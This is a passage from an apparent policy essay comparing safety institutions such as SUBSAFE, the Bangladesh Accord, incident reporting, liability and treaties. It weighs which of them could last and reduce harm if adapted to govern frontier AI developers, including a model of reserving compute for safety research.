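The board's effect on safety is hard to measure. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, according to the National Commission. Accidents per flight therefore fell by more than 95%. But the comparison starts over a decade before the NTSB existed, and aircraft makers and the aviation regulator were also improving safety during that time.

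The US Navy went further and gave its safety engineers the power to reject designs. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost a submarine about every three years for reasons other than combat. The last was the Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Within 54 days, the Navy had set up a programme called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority checks that they comply. By 2011, the Navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines; at the earlier rate, it would have lost about 16. Better submarines probably explain part of the difference. The arrangement resembles the engineering authority that investigators wanted NASA to create after the loss of Columbia. A frontier lab may find it harder to adopt because, unlike the Navy, it has competitors that could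 release a product first.

### A contract instead of a pledge

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people, many of whom worked in its clothing factories. Clothing brands and trade unions responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement.

The Accord used the brands' buying power. Brands agreed to maintain their orders from Bangladesh for five years and to drop any supplier that refused to fix safety problems, according to WSR Network (2017), which promotes such agreements. Three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair from the UN's labour agency governed the Accord (Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020)). Anner (2018) argues in *Binding Power* that this combination changed how brands bought clothes and gave factory owners a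 strong reason to renovate.

The brands have renewed the agreement three times. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* gives the number of companies at each stage. Such an agreement probably would not have existed without the collapse. If the baseline is therefore taken as zero, the retained share is the number of companies remaining divided by the 2015 total.

| Agreement | Companies | Share of the 2015 total |
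|---|---|---|
| First Accord, July 2015 | 220 | 100% |
| 2018 renewal | Over 190 | About 86% |
| 2021 renewal, first year | Over 175 | About 80% |
| 2023 renewal, September 2026 | 248 | 113% |

The number of companies fell for several years, then rose above its earlier level. The current agreement runs for three years and then extends automatically for another three, which should keep it going until late 2029.

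Repairs under the Accord started slowly. After three years, it had completed work at only two of its 1,667 factories. A rival programme run by Walmart, Gap and other North American companies, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, had completed 24, about 3% of its total, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza*. The binding Accord was therefore no faster than the company-led Alliance, but it lasted longer, as the Alliance closed at the end of 2018. By September 2026, Accord factories had on average completed 81% of the repairs that inspectors asked for, by the International Accord's own count.

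That average also leaves out the factories that neither programme covered. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the two programmes together reached only about 63% of workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories. Factory managers told researchers writing for LSE that they had to pay for expensive repairs without loans or other help, although the brands had promised to make sure money was available. The manufacturers' association and the government appeared to oppose continuing the Accord. Since 2020, a Bangladeshi body partly controlled by factory owners has carried out the inspections. Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* reports that the 2021 agreement kept the brands' promises legally enforceable and their compliance under independent oversight.

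The unions that signed the Accord could take a brand to arbitration, but voluntary AI pledges give no one a similar power. Large customers might be able to put comparable pressure on AI developers. If hospitals and banks jointly agreed to buy only from developers that accept inspections, any developer that refused would risk losing sales, even after news coverage had faded.

### Rules made in haste

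Arrangements that last also preserve mistakes. Coffee (2012) recounts in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that critics of the laws that follow financial crashes call them "bubble laws" and "quack corporate governance". They argue that legislators act before anyone understands what went wrong, and that American checks and balances then make the laws hard to repeal. The referendum study gives this worry some support, because it found that many policies stay in place for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want.

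Coffee agrees that rushed laws can go too far. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after several accounting scandals, led to internal-control audits that were too expensive for small firms. Regulators relaxed the requirement in 2006, and Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012. Coffee concludes that such flaws usually disappear quickly and that the larger danger is losing the useful parts of a law along with them. But small firms waited between four and ten years for relief, a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI.

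Review clauses are a partial answer. A review clause makes officials reconsider a rule while it remains in force, whereas a sunset clause ends the rule unless someone renews it. Patashnik recommends short terms for programmes with well-organised beneficiaries, who will fight for renewal, and terms of at least ten years for programmes whose beneficiaries are scattered. The beneficiaries of AI safety rules are mostly scattered, so a review clause suits these rules better than an early expiry date. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 both call for periodic reviews, while the American crash-reporting order will lapse in 2028 unless the regulator acts. A review still gives companies a scheduled chance to ask for weaker rules, so it works best if someone has collected evidence on whether the rule prevents harm.

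### Reporting AI incidents

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries to work out what a system for AI would need. Its designers must decide seven things: what the system is for, who reports to whom, which types of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

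The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. A system meant to punish companies needs named reports and a regulator that can impose penalties, but people will not volunteer their own mistakes to an agency that might fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a country may need separate systems for accountability and for learning. Regulators usually require companies to report severe harm, while near misses more often go to voluntary systems.

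There is unusually good evidence that compulsory reporting can reduce harm. A 2023 study by Kesari found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

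The best-known voluntary system collects aviation safety reports. NASA runs it because, unlike the aviation regulator, NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator can seldom use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. But when the railway regulator copied the design, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

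By November 2025, China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting rules specifically for general-purpose AI. AI therefore has something like the compulsory half of the system, but it mostly lacks the voluntary half, where an engineer could safely describe a near miss. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits, so their work is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one.

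### Liability, outside evaluators and regulators

Liability works best at keeping safety efforts going when it gives companies a reason to watch one another. AI labs don't share the costs of an accident the way nuclear operators do, but a law could make all frontier labs pay part of the damages if one lab caused a disaster larger than its insurance covered. Each lab would then have a reason to ask how its rivals test their models. But AI labs compete for customers more than American utilities do, and they guard their methods closely, so they might refuse inspectors on loan from a rival. Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

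Liability can discourage reporting. Wei and Heim point to evidence that companies sometimes keep fewer records when they fear the records will be used in court. In one survey they cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Lawmakers could protect near-miss reports while still allowing victims to sue over actual harm.

Outside evaluators help most if they keep coming back. METR's work inside Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks, whereas INPO returns to every plant on a schedule the plant does not control. All INPO members pay dues to fund it, so no single utility can dismiss an inspector who gives it a bad rating. An AI company that hires its own auditor can choose a more lenient one the next year. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent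 audits of their safety controls and oversight by a board committee. Its value will depend largely on who selects the auditors and whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

Regulators need staff and money to check all of this. Coffee's account suggests that slow implementation and weak enforcement tend to weaken regulation before legislators change the law. The NRC's planned cuts to inspections show that even a well-established regulator can reduce oversight when the government wants faster development. A multi-year budget makes such reductions harder but cannot prevent them.

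### A fixed share of computing power

A government could also require frontier labs to reserve a fixed share of their computing power for safety research. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models whether it would be wise to commit to a share before knowing how well that research will work. The model follows one lab from the time AI can automate programming until it surpasses the top human experts. The lab divides its computing power between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

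x + s + i = 1

At "full speed", these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the whole period lasts 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months, so even a constant 5% buys more safety research over time. That research builds up knowledge, K, which reduces the danger:

danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−K)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Both generally grow as models become more capable. Knowledge increases each month by:

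0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]

When 5% of computing power is dedicated to safety, half of the learning doesn't depend on that computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. After a year at 5%, safety knowledge (K) is about 1.03, which cuts the danger to 36% of what it would be without that knowledge. Almost tripling the share to 14.8% raises K to 1.40 and cuts the danger to 25% of the level without that knowledge.

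Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are therefore useful for comparing policies but do not predict the actual risk. In the table, capability research continues at full speed and all the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, who lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

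| Safety's share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, starting above a third | 51.0% |

Gan then supposes that the regulator must choose constant shares without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is correct. In some, the research is less productive than expected, and in others its lessons transfer poorly to stronger models. In the ten cases where safety research does not also improve capabilities, choosing without this knowledge raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best constant shares for the correct description. When safety research did improve capabilities, the increase reached 5.9 points. Such research speeds up progress, so the policy costs customers less than expected, and a better-informed regulator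 would have used the savings for more safety work.

Uncertainty about how productive safety research will be is therefore a weak reason to delay a commitment, at least in this model. Compared with keeping the safety share constant, making the same sacrifice at the start of the period lowers the chance of catastrophe by about six percentage points, because knowledge gained early offers protection for the rest of the period. A falling safety share could then be part of a good plan rather than a sign that the company has lost interest. Outsiders would need to see the schedule in advance to tell which it is.

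The model assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce a company's share, so it cannot show whether the company would keep to it. That is a large assumption, because Anthropic has told investors that it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and OpenAI has never published accounts for its 2023 pledge. The model also contains only one lab, so it leaves out how rivals would react. A sensible share does not guarantee safety either, since the chosen policy still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after AI has surpassed the top experts.

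### When warning shots lead to treaties

Some of these arrangements would work better if several countries adopted them. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compared four cases to see when an alarming event leads to an international agreement. It identified five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an existing institution that can bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a ready solution.

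The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 met these conditions unusually well. Radioactive fallout spread across Europe, and scientists could trace it to one Soviet reactor. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had staff who could draft treaties. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and the other on helping countries respond. The conventions' members were still meeting in 2022.

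The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, after a decade of industry resistance. By then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives to the gases that caused the damage. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. Covid-19 did far more immediate harm, but negotiations on a pandemic treaty took over three years. The resulting treaty has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

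The Three Mile Island accident led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States, but not to a treaty, because the harm stayed within one country. After Chernobyl, INPO became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. A national arrangement can therefore be useful abroad years later, when another accident creates demand for it.

Four well-known cases are too few to show which conditions are essential, especially since the conditions come from those same cases. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, perhaps partly because the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gaps. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face incident to its own agents, so the cause was clear, but the incident did little visible harm across borders. There is also no AI institution with the nuclear agency's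 combination of expertise and standing with rival governments.

### Which arrangements have the strongest evidence

The table ranks the arrangements by the strength of the evidence that they last and reduce harm. Compulsory reporting comes first because researchers have compared places with and without it. INPO and the Bangladesh Accord have lasted for many years, but neither has a good comparison group.

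| Arrangement | Evidence | Place in AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compulsory incident reporting | Measured reduction in identity theft; long use in several industries | EU, California, China and South Korea |
| 2. Mutual inspection backed by shared liability | 46 years of full membership at INPO and large gains, alongside other reforms | None |
| 3. Binding contracts | 13 years and three renewals in Bangladesh; repairs mostly self-reported | No close equivalent |
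| 4. Independent investigation | Almost 60 years of the NTSB; its separate effect is unclear | Vehicle crashes, but not general-purpose AI |
| 5. Funded regulators | Mixed, with erosion in finance and planned cuts in nuclear inspection | EU; New York's office starts in 2027 |
| 6. International agreements | A few selected cases | No binding treaty on frontier AI incidents |
| 7. Outside evaluators with standing access | INPO's example, but only months of experience in AI | Partly, in California's audit law and White House policy |
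| 8. Fixed share of computing power | One model and an unverifiable pledge | None |

Arrangements rank low mostly because they have seldom been tried. Even a highly ranked one may not transfer to AI. The railways copied aviation's reporting system closely but could not persuade most companies to join. Compulsory AI reporting avoids that problem, but regulators will need enough staff to notice when a company leaves something out.
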